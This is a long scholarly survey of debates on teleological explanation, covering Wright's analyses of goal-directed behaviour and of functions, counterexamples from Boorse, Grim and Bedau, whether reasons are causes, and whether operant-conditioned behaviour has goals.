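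Cartwright (1986), in *Two Kinds of Teleological Explanation*, thinks this apparent strength is a weakness. She agrees that "bringing about", as Wright understands it, is an ordinary causal process that people can observe, describe and test. But she argues that for anyone who takes teleology seriously, reducing it to ordinary causes means "the teleology is lost".

Her objection assumes that explaining something by its end must involve more than a special pattern of ordinary causes. Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, suggests a less drastic way to keep teleology distinct. Discussing Aristotle, he argues that a teleological explanation can apply to the same events as an ordinary causal one without being replaceable by it. Wright had made a similar argument in 1968, when he denied that a description without goals, however complete, must be equivalent to one with them.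 If this is correct, Wright can accept that only ordinary causes are at work and still hold that talk of goals is indispensable.

### Woodfield's appeal to wanting

Andrew Woodfield's *Teleology*, published in the same year as Wright's book, also offered a single account of human, animal and machine behaviour, but started from wanting. In the basic case, a person who does B in order to achieve G does it because they want G and believe B will help bring it about. Woodfield extended this account to inner states sufficiently like wanting, and Nagel used his tadpole example against this extension. The view easily excludes the water in the channel, because water has nothing like a want.

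It also works well for mistakes. Stout gives the example of someone who waters a plant so that it will not die in a drought. If the plant is already dead, watering it does not tend to save it, but saving it was still the person's goal. The person watered it because they wanted it to survive and believed that water would help. In another of Stout's examples, Boris returns a jacket because he cannot afford it. Given that Boris thinks he can't afford it, it may seem irrelevant to his action whether he really can. Stout calls this move from the facts to the agent's thoughts "the internalist shift", and he rejects it as a general account of explaining action.

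His main objection is that we cannot identify intentions first and then use them to define purposive behaviour, because what it is to have an intention, he argues, depends on how a person would behave in an indefinite number of possible situations. Bennett similarly places belief and desire within a broader theory of goals. The problem is clearest for machines. The obvious candidate for the state of a torpedo that is "like wanting" to hit the ship is whatever makes it steer towards the ship, but the account was supposed to explain steering towards a target.

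This objection does not solve the problem of the dead plant, since a theory based on facts still has to allow for mistakes. Stout suggests that we can understand action for an apparent good as action for a real good, allowing for a certain kind of error. This seems reasonable for the plant, because watering plants in a drought usually does keep them alive. It is less clear how it would apply to someone whose whole method is useless.

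### Nissen on metaphor and impossible goals

Wright believed that people extended the language of goals from human action to animals and machines by metaphor, much as they speak of the leg of a table. On his view, the extended language lost its reference to a purpose in someone's mind but kept its reference to consequence etiology. Nissen argued that there is evidence against the loss of the reference to purpose. He also argued that intentional human action does not have a consequence etiology, so the metaphor could not have carried one over to animals and machines.

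The more serious charge is that human action lacks a consequence etiology, since human actions are our clearest examples of purpose. We naturally say that the woman who exercises for her health does so because she *believes* it will make her healthier, whether or not it will. A defender of Wright can reply that she believes this because exercise does improve health, which researchers discovered and her doctor told her. Stout calls such explanations compound, because the facts explain the belief and the belief explains the action. On this view, the tendency of exercise to improve health helps to cause her exercise through her belief.

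The reply works when people's beliefs come from the facts in this way. It fails for an eighteenth-century patient who had a doctor bleed him to cure a fever. His goal was to get well, but bloodletting did not tend to cure fevers, so no such tendency can explain why he agreed to it.

Nissen also objected that Wright's analysis cannot account for "unrequired" behaviour directed at impossible goals. Wright had argued against Braithwaite in 1968 that a fish struggling in a net is trying to get free even if its situation and the laws of nature make escape impossible. Since struggling does not tend to free the fish from this net, the example is also a problem for Wright's own first condition.

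One possible answer is that fish struggle because that kind of behaviour often frees them from other things, such as weeds. Another is to go back to Taylor's word "required", since the fish could not get free without struggling, even if struggling is not enough.

Neither answer works for an alchemist who recites a spell to turn lead into gold. Such spells never produce gold, and making gold does not require one. This seems to be why Nissen specified *unrequired* behaviour. Woodfield's approach can account for the case, because the alchemist wants gold and believes in the spell. It is hard to think of an equally clear example involving a machine or an animal without beliefs. The objection therefore counts most against Wright's claim that a single analysis covers human action as well.

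### Are reasons causes?

If the alchemist recites the spell because of what he wants and believes, we can still ask what this "because" means. In 1961 the philosopher A. I. Melden argued that a motive explains an action in an altogether different sense from the way a spark explains an explosion. He thought we cannot understand what a motive is without referring to the action it is a motive for. Melden and others concluded that a motive and its action are too closely connected for one to cause the other.

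Donald Davidson rejected this conclusion in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). *Functional Explanations* (2014) sets out the central reply, that two *descriptions* can be logically connected even when the things they describe are causally connected. For example, if we describe a burn as sunburn, it follows logically that the sun produced it, but the sun is still its cause.

According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. He called this pair of states the "primary reason" and held that it causes the action. The main argument for this concerns the difference between having a reason and acting for it. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* (Speaks 2004) gives the example of someone who wants to get to class on time, believes that getting up early will help, and does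 get up early. They might still have got up early for a different reason, such as to phone a friend. Davidson's explanation is that, in that case, the wish to be on time did not cause them to get up. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to explain the difference in some other way.

But causation alone isn't enough to make an action intentional. According to Löhrer's *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values* (2016), the orthodox view is that reasons must cause the action "in the right way". Davidson himself gave the best-known problem case in 1973. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought upsets him so much that his hands shake and he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not let go on purpose. Stout warns that the theory becomes circular if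 we can only tell whether the causes worked in the right way by checking whether the action was intentional.

Wright's second condition helps somewhat here. Suppose the climber could have got rid of the weight only by gripping harder. Someone acting for that purpose would have gripped harder, but a man with shaking hands would still have lost his grip. The climber's movement therefore depends on his thought about the weight, but not on whether the movement tends to get rid of it.

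George Wilson responded to Davidson's challenge by appealing to purpose instead of causation. In his view, a desire explains an action because the person performed the action *for the purpose of* satisfying that desire. Speaks interprets this as a claim about an intention directed at the particular act. When the student gets up to phone a friend, they intend that this particular act of getting up will let them make the call. Because the intention is about this act, Wilson may not need a causal link to connect the intention with the act.

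Speaks thinks this gives Wilson part of an answer, but he raises several difficulties. Davidson could agree that the student got up in order to phone, and then explain "in order to" in terms of causes. People also do some things just for their own sake. Finally, Wilson needs the idea of consciously directing a movement at a goal, which he cannot explain just by saying what the intention is about.

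Stout is blunter in rejecting attempts to remove causation from teleological explanation. He argues that someone who asks why an action happened may want to know what made it happen, and that a teleological explanation can satisfy them. He concludes that such an explanation must be causal.

Scott Sehon defended the opposite view in *Teleological Realism* (2005). He accepts that beliefs and desires are real but denies that they cause behaviour. Instead, they help us work out what someone's goal is. Walden's (2006) review illustrates the method with Telemachus, who travels to Sparta in Homer's *Odyssey* to find his father. On Sehon's view, we look for a goal that the journey suits well and that is as valuable as possible, given Telemachus's beliefs, desires and circumstances. A good feast or a break from the palace might also have been a reason to travel, but finding his father matters more.

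Sehon knows that this might look like a causal explanation in different words, so he points to a difference in what the two kinds of explanation imply. Both imply that, other things being equal, Telemachus would not have gone to Sparta without the goal or the desire. But Sehon claims that only the teleological explanation implies that he would have gone to Troy if finding his father had required it. Walden doubts that it implies this. He argues that we want to know why Telemachus went to Sparta, and that learning he would have gone anywhere doesn't help.

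Walden's argument is not very convincing. Sehon's claim concerns only places that the search might have required, and it distinguishes a son looking for his father from a traveller who simply likes Sparta. But a similar claim is true of a homing torpedo, which would have turned left if hitting the ship had required a left turn. Since ordinary causes produce the torpedo's turns, such a claim cannot show that an explanation is not causal.

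## Wright's analysis of functions and its counterexamples, 1973 to 1992

Wright's conditions for goals apply to behaviour, such as the rabbit's running or the torpedo's turns. In "Functions" (1973) he applied the same idea to organs, parts and artefacts. He began by arguing that existing definitions could not distinguish what a thing is for from what it happens to do well.

### Useful accidents

In 1964 John Canfield proposed that anything an organ does that is useful to the animal is one of its functions. By "useful" he meant, roughly, that it makes the animal more likely to survive or have descendants. The liver secretes bile, which helps an animal digest fat, so secreting bile is one of the liver's functions. Wright objected that things can be useful by accident. A soldier's belt buckle might stop a bullet and save his life, but stopping bullets would not be its function. This example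 might not count against Canfield, who was writing about biology, but organs can be useful by accident too, as when a patient's abnormal heartbeat leads a doctor to discover a dangerous fault.

In 1969, Morton Beckner defined function by contribution instead of usefulness. Roughly, a part has a function if it contributes to an activity within a system where many parts support one another's activities. Animals and car engines are systems of this kind. Wright imagined a small nut that works loose in an engine and falls under the adjustment screw of a badly set valve. By luck it corrects the setting, and the engine runs smoothly. The nut contributes as much as many other parts do, but nobody would call adjusting the valve its function.

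We might still say the nut is functioning *as* a valve adjuster. In *Further Notes on Functions*, Patrick Grim (1977) describes a stuffed moose head in his study that functions as a hat rack and sometimes holds coats and umbrellas, although it is really a decoration. Wright was analysing the function a thing has, not every use people find for it.

### Why a thing is there

People often ask about a function by asking why something is there. "What is that button for?" and "Why is there a button there?" can be the same question with the same answer. The buckle is not on the soldier's belt because it stops bullets, and the nut is not under the screw because it adjusts the valve. Wright concluded that the definitions of Canfield and Beckner lacked this "because". On his analysis, a thing X has the function of doing Z if and only if:

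(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) X's doing Z is a consequence of its being there.

"Is there" can mean that a thing exists, that it is in a particular place, or that animals of a certain kind have it. "Because" has its everyday sense, in which one factor among several can be the reason for something. "Consequence" means an effect, not the conclusion of an argument.

Wright used the example of oxygen in human blood to show why condition (a) is not enough without (b). Blood can carry plenty of oxygen only because oxygen combines with haemoglobin, a protein in red blood cells. So oxygen is there because it combines with haemoglobin, as (a) requires. But the oxygen's function is to release energy in the body's tissues, not to combine with haemoglobin. Combining with haemoglobin fails (b), because it is how oxygen comes to be in the blood and not a result of its being there. Releasing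 energy meets both conditions, because it results from the oxygen's being there and helps to explain why animals have oxygen in their blood at all.

This condition relies on the difference between causes and effects, which Wright did not try to define. He doubted that causes differ from effects simply by coming first. He also thought that a definition based on what people can manipulate would apply to even fewer cases.

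### Selection for a consequence

The effect of a dashboard button can explain why it is there, because an engineer who knew what it would do put it there. The effect of hearts can also explain why animals have them, through natural selection. Wright called both processes "consequence-selection", since in each case something is there because of an advantage that results from it. This let him apply the same formula to artefacts and organs without supposing that anyone chose the organs.

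Wright distinguished selection in this sense from mere discrimination. A sieve holds back large stones and lets small ones through, but not because of any advantage that results. His own example is a traveller who picks an airline because its planes have five seats across. The traveller doesn't mention an advantage, but this is selection of the relevant kind only if one, such as more elbow room, underlies the choice.

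An engineer can choose a part for an effect that no such part has ever had, while natural selection can only favour effects that have already occurred. Wright thought this kind of difference did not matter for his purposes, because both processes produce a consequence etiology. But strictly, (a) and (b) require only that a thing be there because of what it does. It need not have been selected or give any advantage, and most of the later counterexamples depend on this.

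### The ripple and the washer button

In 1973 Wright used the example of a factory's conveyor belt to show that something with an accidental origin can acquire a function. By chance, the belt has a ripple that sorts the objects on it, and the workers notice this and leave the ripple alone. The ripple seems to fit Wright's formula, since it is still there because it sorts the objects, and the sorting results from its being there.

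By 1976 he had decided that this was a mistake, because the ripple did not *get* there through what it does. He now treated the ripple as a derivative case. If the workers have good reason to keep it, a designer would, in suitable circumstances, have had good reason to include it. If the ripple had not got there by luck, it *would* have come to be there because of what it does. Wright suggested calling this a "subjunctive consequence-etiology". The change makes his analysis stricter than its wording suggests, since "is there" naturally covers staying as well as arriving.

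The windscreen washer on a car raises a different difficulty, that of functions that are never performed. Wright held that the function of the dashboard button is to activate the washer, even if the owner never takes the car out of the garage, or the system leaves the factory defective and is never repaired. Most people would probably agree. Grim adds that a miswired light switch is for turning on the light, the claws of a crab living alone in an aquarium are for warding off attackers, and the ears of a deaf white cat are for hearing, although none of these things will ever happen.

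Charlie's claws are the easiest to reconcile with the formula. They would ward off an attacker if one came, so they satisfy it if we read "does Z" as "would do Z on a suitable occasion". But the defective button and Snowball's ears would not work on any occasion. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functional explanation*, condition (b) excludes them because it requires the item to actually have the effect.

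A natural reply is that the formula applies to kinds. Buttons of this kind are on dashboards because they activate washers, and the defective button is there because it is one of them. This reply needs a way to choose the kind, because the defective button also belongs to the kind "buttons that do nothing". We presumably group it with the working buttons because the same design explains why all of them are there. The grouping therefore depends on history, which suits an etiological account.

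### Plankton that follow the light

A behaviour's function can differ from its goal. Wright's example is freshwater plankton, which swim up and down each day as the light changes. An experimenter who moves a lamp can show that the plankton adjust their depth to keep the light around them roughly constant. According to Wright, keeping the light constant is the goal of this behaviour, but its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen in the water normally varies with sunlight.

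Okasha corrects the biology, noting that light is the main cue the plankton respond to, but that the behaviour more likely evolved for a benefit correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. On this version, the behaviour's goal still differs from its function.

Wright also thought that the function of a behaviour could be a later consequence of reaching its goal. Okasha doubts this. Suppose a behaviour leads to a goal, and reaching the goal leads to a benefit that helps the animal survive. Then reaching the goal also helps the animal survive, so it is an equally good candidate for the function. Which of these consequences we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

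This doubt may apply to Okasha's own version. If the predators are fish that hunt by sight, dim water protects the plankton because the fish cannot see them in it. Staying in dim light would then contribute to the plankton's safety, not just accompany it, so by Okasha's argument it could also count as the function. The example works better if deep water is safer for another reason, such as the fish staying near the surface. Biologists could find out which explanation is right by lighting up the deep water and seeing whether the plankton there were still safe.

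### Boorse's hose, obese man and hornet

In *Wright on functions* (1976), the philosopher Christopher Boorse gave several cases that meet both conditions but do not involve functions. In one of them, a scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. He notices a break in the hose, but before he can mend it he breathes in the escaping gas and falls unconscious. The break releases the gas, so (b) holds. If it had not done so, he would have mended it, so the break is there because it releases the gas, and (a) holds too. Wright's analysis therefore implies that the function of the break is to release gas, which is absurd.

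Boorse also describes an obese man who does not exercise because of his weight and stays obese because he does not exercise. Preventing exercise is a consequence of his obesity and helps explain why he is still obese, but it is not the function of obesity. In Boorse's third case, a hornet buzzing in a woodshed frightens a farmer so much that he keeps putting off going in to kill it. The hornet is there because it frightens him, and his fright results from its being there.

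All three cases depend on reading "is there" as "is still there". The hose may have split from wear, and the hornet may have flown in through a gap in the wall. If Wright restricted (a) to how things arrive, as he did with the ripple in 1976, he could exclude both. He could still keep the ripple's derivative function, because no one would have had a reason to put the break or the hornet there.

The obese man is harder to exclude in this way. Suppose his weight in March kept him from exercising, and he gained more in April as a result. His April weight was then partly due to the effects of his March weight. This is rather like the usual explanation of hearts, which exist now because earlier hearts pumped blood. If the past effects of hearts are enough to satisfy (a), it is not obvious why the past effects of his weight are not.

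The restriction is also less attractive than it looks, because something can persist for a good reason even if it first arrived for no reason. A builder who finds an old beam in a house and keeps it because it holds up the ceiling would surely say the beam is now for holding up the ceiling. A better revision of the analysis would explain why keeping the beam is different from failing to mend the hose.

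### Pebbles and sticks in a stream

Another well-known example involves no people, so it avoids any worry that their involvement makes these cases misleading. In the *Routledge Encyclopedia*'s version, a pebble props up a rock in a stream, and the current would wash the pebble away if the rock were not there. On Wright's analysis, the pebble therefore has the function of propping up the rock.

This shows only that the pebble is there because of the *rock*, but condition (a) requires it to be there because it *props up* the rock. We can add that the rock's weight holds the pebble in place, so the current would carry the pebble away if it stopped supporting the rock. Both conditions then hold. Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a similar example of a small rock holding up a larger one in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity* (1993).

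Mark Bedau described a related case in "Where's the Good in Teleology?" (1992). A stick floating down a stream catches on a rock and creates a backwash, which holds the stick against the rock. The stick then creates the backwash partly because the backwash keeps it in place. This case has the same structure as an earlier problem for Wright's analysis of goals, in which fast-flowing water keeps its own channel clear of silt.

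The stream cases show that a feedback loop can satisfy Wright's conditions without any teleology. Whenever an effect helps maintain its own cause, the cause is still there because of what it does. Many physical processes work this way, much as Nagel found that many things settle into a steady state.

### Functions as contributions to goals

Boorse proposed replacing Wright's analysis with the view that a part performs a function when it contributes to a goal of a goal-directed system. Context determines which contributions count as "a function" or "the function" of the part. This view easily excludes the broken hose and the pebble, because releasing the gas serves no goal of the scientist's and the stream has no goals. The hornet is a less clear case, because frightening the farmer helps it stay alive.

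Boorse started from Sommerhoff's definition of goal-directed action. An action is directed at a goal if the goal requires it and if, within some range of circumstances, the action would have changed in whatever way the goal required. To deal with the cat at the empty mousehole, Boorse also allowed actions that are merely appropriate to the goal, as crouching at mouseholes is to catching mice. To exclude cream and other unwanted goals, he added that the behaviour must come from an internal mechanism that normally guides the pursuit of this goal and not the others.

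Grim replied with a cat whose main goal is to look sinister. She also catches mice and annoys her owner, but always as sinisterly as she can, so the same mechanism guides everything she does. When she crouches by a mousehole only to look sinister, no mechanism is specific to that goal, and Boorse's test fails to identify it. The example is fanciful, but people often have a broad aim that shapes how they pursue narrower ones. Grim also pointed out that someone may pursue a goal by easy means but would have abandoned it if the only means had been strenuous. Their action has a goal, although it would not have changed in whatever way the goal required.

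Grim's objections to Boorse's account of functions vary in strength. He imagines a contraption that makes pretty patterns on a screen and depends on the snoring of a retired professor who knows nothing about it. The snoring contributes to the contraption's goal, but it sounds odd to say that the professor is performing the function of snoring. Boorse could perhaps accept that oddness. Grim's best example is the washer button in a car. Wright had claimed that a defective washer still has its function, which Boorse dismissed as a "curious ruling". Grim replies that if having a function depended on performing it at some time, we could not know what a new button was for until someone pressed it, and a car that exploded before then would have had a button with no function.

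Wright's analysis therefore counts too many things as functions, and Boorse's has trouble with things that have a function but never perform it. Mihnea Capraru has since combined the two by taking an etiological account and adding a subordinate requirement of contribution to a goal. He argues that the combined account assigns neither too many functions nor too few, and that it works for both evolution and human intention.

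### Restricting the kind of selection

Another way to exclude Boorse's cases is to add selection to the definition, since Wright had relied on selection to explain how a thing can be there because of its effects. The scientist does not choose the break in the hose for its effect, and nothing selects the pebble, but the builder chooses to keep the old beam because of what it does. This change would give the right answers and still group selection by engineers with selection by nature, as Wright did.

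But "selection" then needs a definition, because a current that removes some pebbles and leaves others could also be said to select. Appealing to advantage would exclude the current, but "advantage" would then need a definition too. Many philosophers have preferred to follow evolutionary biology. On this approach, as the *Routledge Encyclopedia* explains, selection requires that things with a feature reproduce or get copied more than competing things without it. The feature's function is the effect that gave them this success.

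Godfrey-Smith describes Millikan's version of the repair, which restricts the kinds of thing that can have functions. In her theory, roughly, an item has a function only if it belongs to a line of copies whose earlier members had the effect. A pebble is not a copy of earlier pebbles, and the break in the hose is not a copy of earlier breaks. The obese man's weight also does not belong to a population in which heavier and lighter versions compete to reproduce themselves.

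The hornet does come from a long line of hornets. If buzzing spread among them partly because it frightened off large animals, frightening the farmer may be one of its functions, but not if buzzing is only a by-product of flying. Either answer seems reasonable, and neither depends on whether this farmer stays out of his shed. The repair also allows for malfunction, because Snowball's ears can have the function of hearing if her ancestors' ears helped them by letting them hear.

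It fits artefacts less well. The first washer button had no predecessors, yet it already had a function, because an engineer intended it to do something. According to the *Routledge Encyclopedia*, it is doubtful that ancestry and copying apply clearly outside biology. Later theories that include natural selection in the definition of function therefore usually need a separate account of inventions, or a broader idea of selection that includes trying out designs in the imagination.

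### Requiring that the effect be good

Bedau thought that adding a requirement of selection would not repair Wright's analysis. In 1991 he imagined a lifeless world in which crystals undergo natural selection. Some crystals leave more copies than others because of an effect of their structure, so the effect explains why that structure has become common. Yet in Bedau's view, nothing in that world has a function, because nothing there happens for the sake of anything else. Our intuitions about reproducing crystals may be less reliable than those about pebbles, and anyone willing to attribute functions to the crystals will not find the example persuasive.

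Bedau diagnosed the stick in the stream as he did the marble in the bowl, by arguing that the effect does no good to anyone or anything. On this view, a teleological explanation requires the effect to be good. Pumping blood is good for an animal, and washing a windscreen is good for a driver. But the backwash is not good for the stick, the escape of the gas is bad for the scientist, and not exercising is bad for the obese man.

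The hornet example shows that this condition cannot simply be added to the list. Frightening the farmer is good for the hornet because it keeps the hornet alive, so all the conditions would hold and the hornet would be there *in order to* frighten the farmer. The analysis can exclude this result only if the goodness of the effect must itself be part of the explanation. Here it is not, because the farmer stays out from fear and would do so even if the hornet gained nothing by it. Bedau distinguished weaker and stronger forms of teleology by the part value plays in the explanation, and excluding the hornet case seems to require one of the stronger forms.

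This demand is easy to meet for human choices, since the engineer installed the button because she thought a clean windscreen would be good for drivers. It is harder to meet for hearts, because natural selection favours whatever leads to more descendants, whether or not this is otherwise good for the animal. A defender could say that survival and reproduction are what is good for living things, but a critic could then ask why the spread of a crystal is not good for the crystal.

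The condition must also specify whose good matters. A thumbscrew's function is to cause pain, and a wasp's sting has the function of injuring other animals, but neither effect is good for the victim. The good must be relative to the torturer's purposes or to the wasp. In the torturer's case, "good" can only mean that the pain serves a purpose, not that it is morally good.

### Wright's conclusion in 2013

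Forty years after his article, Wright wrote the epilogue to Huneman's *Functions: selection and mechanisms* (2013), a collection of essays. He recalled that the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon had objected to including consequences in a causal history, since only earlier events could belong there. Wright had set out to show that we legitimately explain things by their consequences. He still believed this, but now accepted that such explanations are not always teleological.

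In his example, someone grasps a metal post and an electric current passes through their body. The current makes them unable to let go, and letting go would break the circuit. The current is flowing partly because it stops them from letting go, but not *in order to* stop them. Like the pebble, it meets Wright's 1973 conditions without having a function.

Wright concluded that the consequence must be a "virtue", meaning that it is good for something, and that its being a virtue must help cause the thing it explains. He called this kind of causal history a "virtue etiology". This brings his view close to Bedau's, and it excludes the hornet case because the benefit to the hornet does not affect the farmer.

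For artefacts, he took the relevant virtues from the activities in which people use them. Some stovetops have a raised panel at the back, called a backsplash, which makes it easier to clean up after cooking. Such virtues are often comparative. Car engines with two intake valves in each cylinder have them so that air and fuel can get in more easily than with one. Three or six might be better still, and the question of why there are only two needs a different answer, perhaps about cost.

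The epilogue also applies functional explanations to kinds instead of individuals. Stovetops have backsplashes *in order to* make cleaning easier, but a particular stovetop, which may never leave the showroom, has one only *because* backsplashes do this. Similarly, ducks have webbed feet in order to swim, while a particular duck, Sonya, has hers only because webbed feet help ducks swim. (Wright thinks it is loose but harmless to say that Sonya has hers in order to swim.) This deals with the defective washer button more directly than the original formula does.

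It also suggests a different view of the ripple in the conveyor belt. Most motorcycles have separate controls for the front and rear brakes, which lets riders adjust each one independently. Wright thinks this arrangement almost certainly arose for another reason. Early motorcycles had only rear brakes, and when they needed more stopping power, adding a separate front brake was the easiest solution. Makers kept the arrangement because it proved useful. Like the ripple, it stayed because of an advantage that did not explain its origin, but Wright presents it as a typical case of function, not a derivative one. The difference may be that makers repeat the arrangement in new motorcycles because of its advantage, while the ripple is a single flaw in a single belt.

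Wright had thought from the start that purposive behaviour reveals more about teleology than functions do, and by 2013 he was even more convinced. The virtues of artefacts come from the people who use them, but when an animal acts, the relevant good depends on the animal's own interests. Observers can discover these interests or be wrong about them. If a rabbit keeps digging in a pile of grey stones, we might guess that it wants shelter, then find that it wants the one blue stone in the pile because it likes blue things.

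Whether an action is a good thing to do also depends on the animal's abilities. Running from a faster dog is probably a rabbit's best option, but it would not be if the rabbit could climb trees. We therefore have to work out an animal's interests and abilities together, using each to correct our view of the other. Wright compares this apparently circular method to ordinary diagnosis, in which we start with some suspicions and revise them as evidence comes in.

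This account handles failure better than the requirement that behaviour tend to reach its goal. A doomed rabbit is *trying* to escape, and it runs because running was a good thing to try. Similarly, struggling may be the best option for the fish in the net even if it has no chance of getting free. It is less clear why reciting a spell would be a good thing for the alchemist to try, unless his false beliefs count among the limits on his abilities. The torpedo presents the opposite difficulty, because its method works but it has no interests. Wright mentions that machines can be goal-directed without being agents, but he does not explain what would count as a virtue in their case.

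## Does learned behaviour have goals? The debate from 1976

Wright's formula required goal-directed behaviour to occur because it tends to bring about its goal, but did not specify how such a tendency could affect an animal. One way is through learning from experience. Jon Ringen and Douglas Porpora disagreed about whether behaviour learned through reward meets Wright's conditions. Meanwhile, psychologists developed an experiment that can distinguish two animals with the same history of reward.

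### The rat and the lever

A hungry rat exploring a small chamber happens to press a lever, which releases a food pellet. The rat eats the pellet, and over the next few sessions it presses the lever more often. This is operant conditioning, in which the consequences of a behaviour change how often an animal produces it. *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding* explains that the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who first studied it systematically, analysed it into a cue, a response and a consequence. If the lever works only while a light is on, the rat learns to press when it sees the light. Psychologists call the pellet a reinforcer because it makes the response more frequent. If the pellets stop, the rat gradually stops pressing, which they call extinction.

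Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned in a different way. A dog that hears a bell before each meal starts to salivate at the sound. The meal arrives whether or not the dog salivates, whereas the rat's pellets depend on what the rat does. Skinner called responses like the dog's "respondent".

Skinner thought that operant conditioning resembles evolution. Traits that help animals reproduce become common in a species, and movements that bring food become common in a rat's behaviour. He called both processes "selection by consequences". According to *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, he thought this form of causation exists only in living things and in machines that living things have made. The comparison fits Wright's account, since he had used natural selection to explain how an organ can be there because of what it does.

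### Ringen's case for operant goals

Skinner also claimed that "operant behavior is essentially the field of purpose". In *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (1976), Ringen used Charles Taylor's analysis of goals to examine this claim and found support of a fairly restricted kind. This result was awkward for Taylor, who had regarded all behaviourist psychology as mechanistic. Ringen argued that not all behaviourist research programmes are.

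Skinner's programme might be an exception, partly because of how psychologists count lever presses. They count anything that pushes the lever down, whether the rat uses a paw, its nose or its teeth, so they classify the behaviour by its effect. Taylor similarly grouped a predator's killing and climbing together because both lead to a meal. The light also marks the occasions on which pressing is rewarded, rather than setting off a press as a tap on the knee sets off a kick.

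None of this establishes that the rat presses *in order to* get food. A psychologist could also classify the clatter of falling branches by its effect. Wright's second condition is supposed to supply what is missing, and Porpora's objection concerns how to read that condition.

### The ambiguity in "because it tends to"

Suppose someone disconnects the food dispenser overnight. The next morning the rat goes to the lever and presses it. Does it press because pressing tends to bring about food?

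The answer depends on which presses the question is about. Pressing does not bring food this morning, so the rat can't be pressing because presses now tend to bring food. But pressing brought food on earlier days, and the rat would not be pressing now if it hadn't. Wright's phrase "because it tends to bring about G" could mean that the behaviour occurs because it would lead to the goal in the present situation, or because behaviour of that kind has led to the goal before. The two readings usually agree, since a lever that worked yesterday generally works today.

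Porpora (1980), in *Operant Conditioning and Teleology*, argued against Ringen that operant conditioning is not a teleological form of explanation. On his view, the rat's behaviour depends on its history of reinforcement, not on what will follow the present press. Explaining the behaviour by that history means citing past causes, as all stimulus-response explanations do, so Taylor's criticism of the behaviourists applies to Skinner as well. Millikan had wanted to interpret Wright's condition as referring to the past. Porpora agreed that operant conditioning works through the past, but he concluded that it is not teleological for that reason.

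One reply is that operant laws explain changes in the rate of pressing, not single presses. The rat presses less often after the dispenser is disconnected, so its rate of pressing follows, with a delay, what pressing now brings about. This is a fair point about rates, but it doesn't apply to the first press of the morning, which the rat would have made whether or not the dispenser was working.

Porpora also argued that operant conditioning implicitly assumes a teleological capacity, and that anyone who admits this capacity no longer needs the principle of conditioning. An injured rat illustrates how such an argument might go. If a rat has always pressed a lever with its right paw and then injures that paw, it may use its left paw or its nose, although pressing that way has never earned it a pellet. To say that conditioning strengthened "pressing the lever", rather than a movement of the right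 paw, seems to assume that the rat can choose movements for what they achieve. A follower of Skinner could answer that rats vary their movements from the start, so training rewards many ways of pressing. This answer is weaker when an animal presses in a way it has never tried before.

### Why Ringen turned to belief and desire

Ringen replied in *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* (1985) that the ambiguity is useful because it lets Wright's analysis accommodate counterexamples to Porpora's analysis and allows for the claim that some operant behaviour is goal-directed.

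The disconnected dispenser can serve as a counterexample of this kind. On a strict present-day reading, yesterday's last press was directed at food and this morning's first press is not, which is hard to believe when the rat is just as hungry and behaves the same way. The rat seems to be trying to get food and failing, like the cat at the empty mousehole, and Wright's looser wording lets us say so.

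But when we ask why this morning's press still counts as an attempt to get food, the natural answer is that the rat wants food and *thinks* the lever will produce it. This explains the rat's goal by attributing a desire and a belief to it. Ringen concluded that our ordinary idea of goal-directedness may be closely connected with belief and desire, and recognised that this suggested a criticism of his own earlier position. If an animal needs beliefs and desires to have a goal, a history of reinforcement is not enough unless it also gives the animal something like them.

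The difficulty is clearer in a human example, in which a lecturer's students secretly agree to look interested whenever he moves towards the window. After a few weeks he gives most of his lectures from there without knowing why. Standing by the window tends to make the students look interested, and he stands there because it has done so in the past, so both of Wright's conditions hold on the historical reading. But many people would deny that he stands there *in order to* make them look interested, because he doesn't know that it has this effect.

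Some behaviour analysts would still accept the historical reading. According to a summary by the Behaviorist Book Club, Lazzeri and colleagues argued in 2025 that one can legitimately say a rat presses the lever to get food, provided this means that past deliveries of food have selected the pressing. This gives "in order to" a clear use in the laboratory. It also commits them to saying that the lecturer stands by the window in order to interest his students.

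If goals involve belief and desire, we need some way to decide which animals have them. Bennett suggests one in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue may appear to want the fly and to think that flicking its tongue will get it. But if a single, fairly simple mechanism links the fly's nearness to the tongue's movement, wanting and thinking add little to the explanation. They are more useful when many different mechanisms produce behaviour that has nothing in common except what it achieves. By this standard, we have more reason to attribute beliefs and desires to a rat that gets food by pressing, pulling, climbing and digging than to the chameleon. The standard is a matter of degree, and Bennett accepts that many cases will fall in between.

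### Dretske on what learning does

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske tried to show how learning could produce beliefs. Suppose that a state of the rat's brain, C, occurs when and only when the light is on. Dretske would say that C *indicates* the light, as smoke indicates fire. Before training, C has no particular effect on the rat's paws. During training, presses made while the light is on produce food, which gradually strengthens the connection between C and the pressing movement, M, until C causes M.

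The connection grew because C indicated the light. If C had occurred at random, presses made during C would have earned no more food than other presses, and C would not have come to control the paw. C therefore now causes M partly because of what C indicates. On Dretske's theory, C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, so if an electrical fault in the brain produces C in the dark, C misrepresents the light as being on.

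Dretske distinguished what triggers a behaviour from what structures it. When a room cools, the drop in temperature triggers the furnace, but the electrician's wiring of the thermostat explains why the drop turns on the furnace rather than, say, opening the garage door. Similarly, the light triggers the rat's pressing, and training explains why the light has that effect. Desire also plays a part, because a pellet reinforces pressing only if the rat is in a state, such as hunger, that makes food rewarding.

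Dretske did not extend the account to inherited reflexes. Some moths swerve when they hear a bat, and natural selection explains why moths with this reflex are common. But in his view it does not explain why a particular moth's nerves connect hearing to swerving, because that depends on the genes the moth inherited. Training, by contrast, changed the rat itself. On his account, the rat's lever press may therefore be explained by what it believes and wants, while a purely inborn reaction to a fox would not be. Wright's conditions do not distinguish learned from inherited behaviour in this way.

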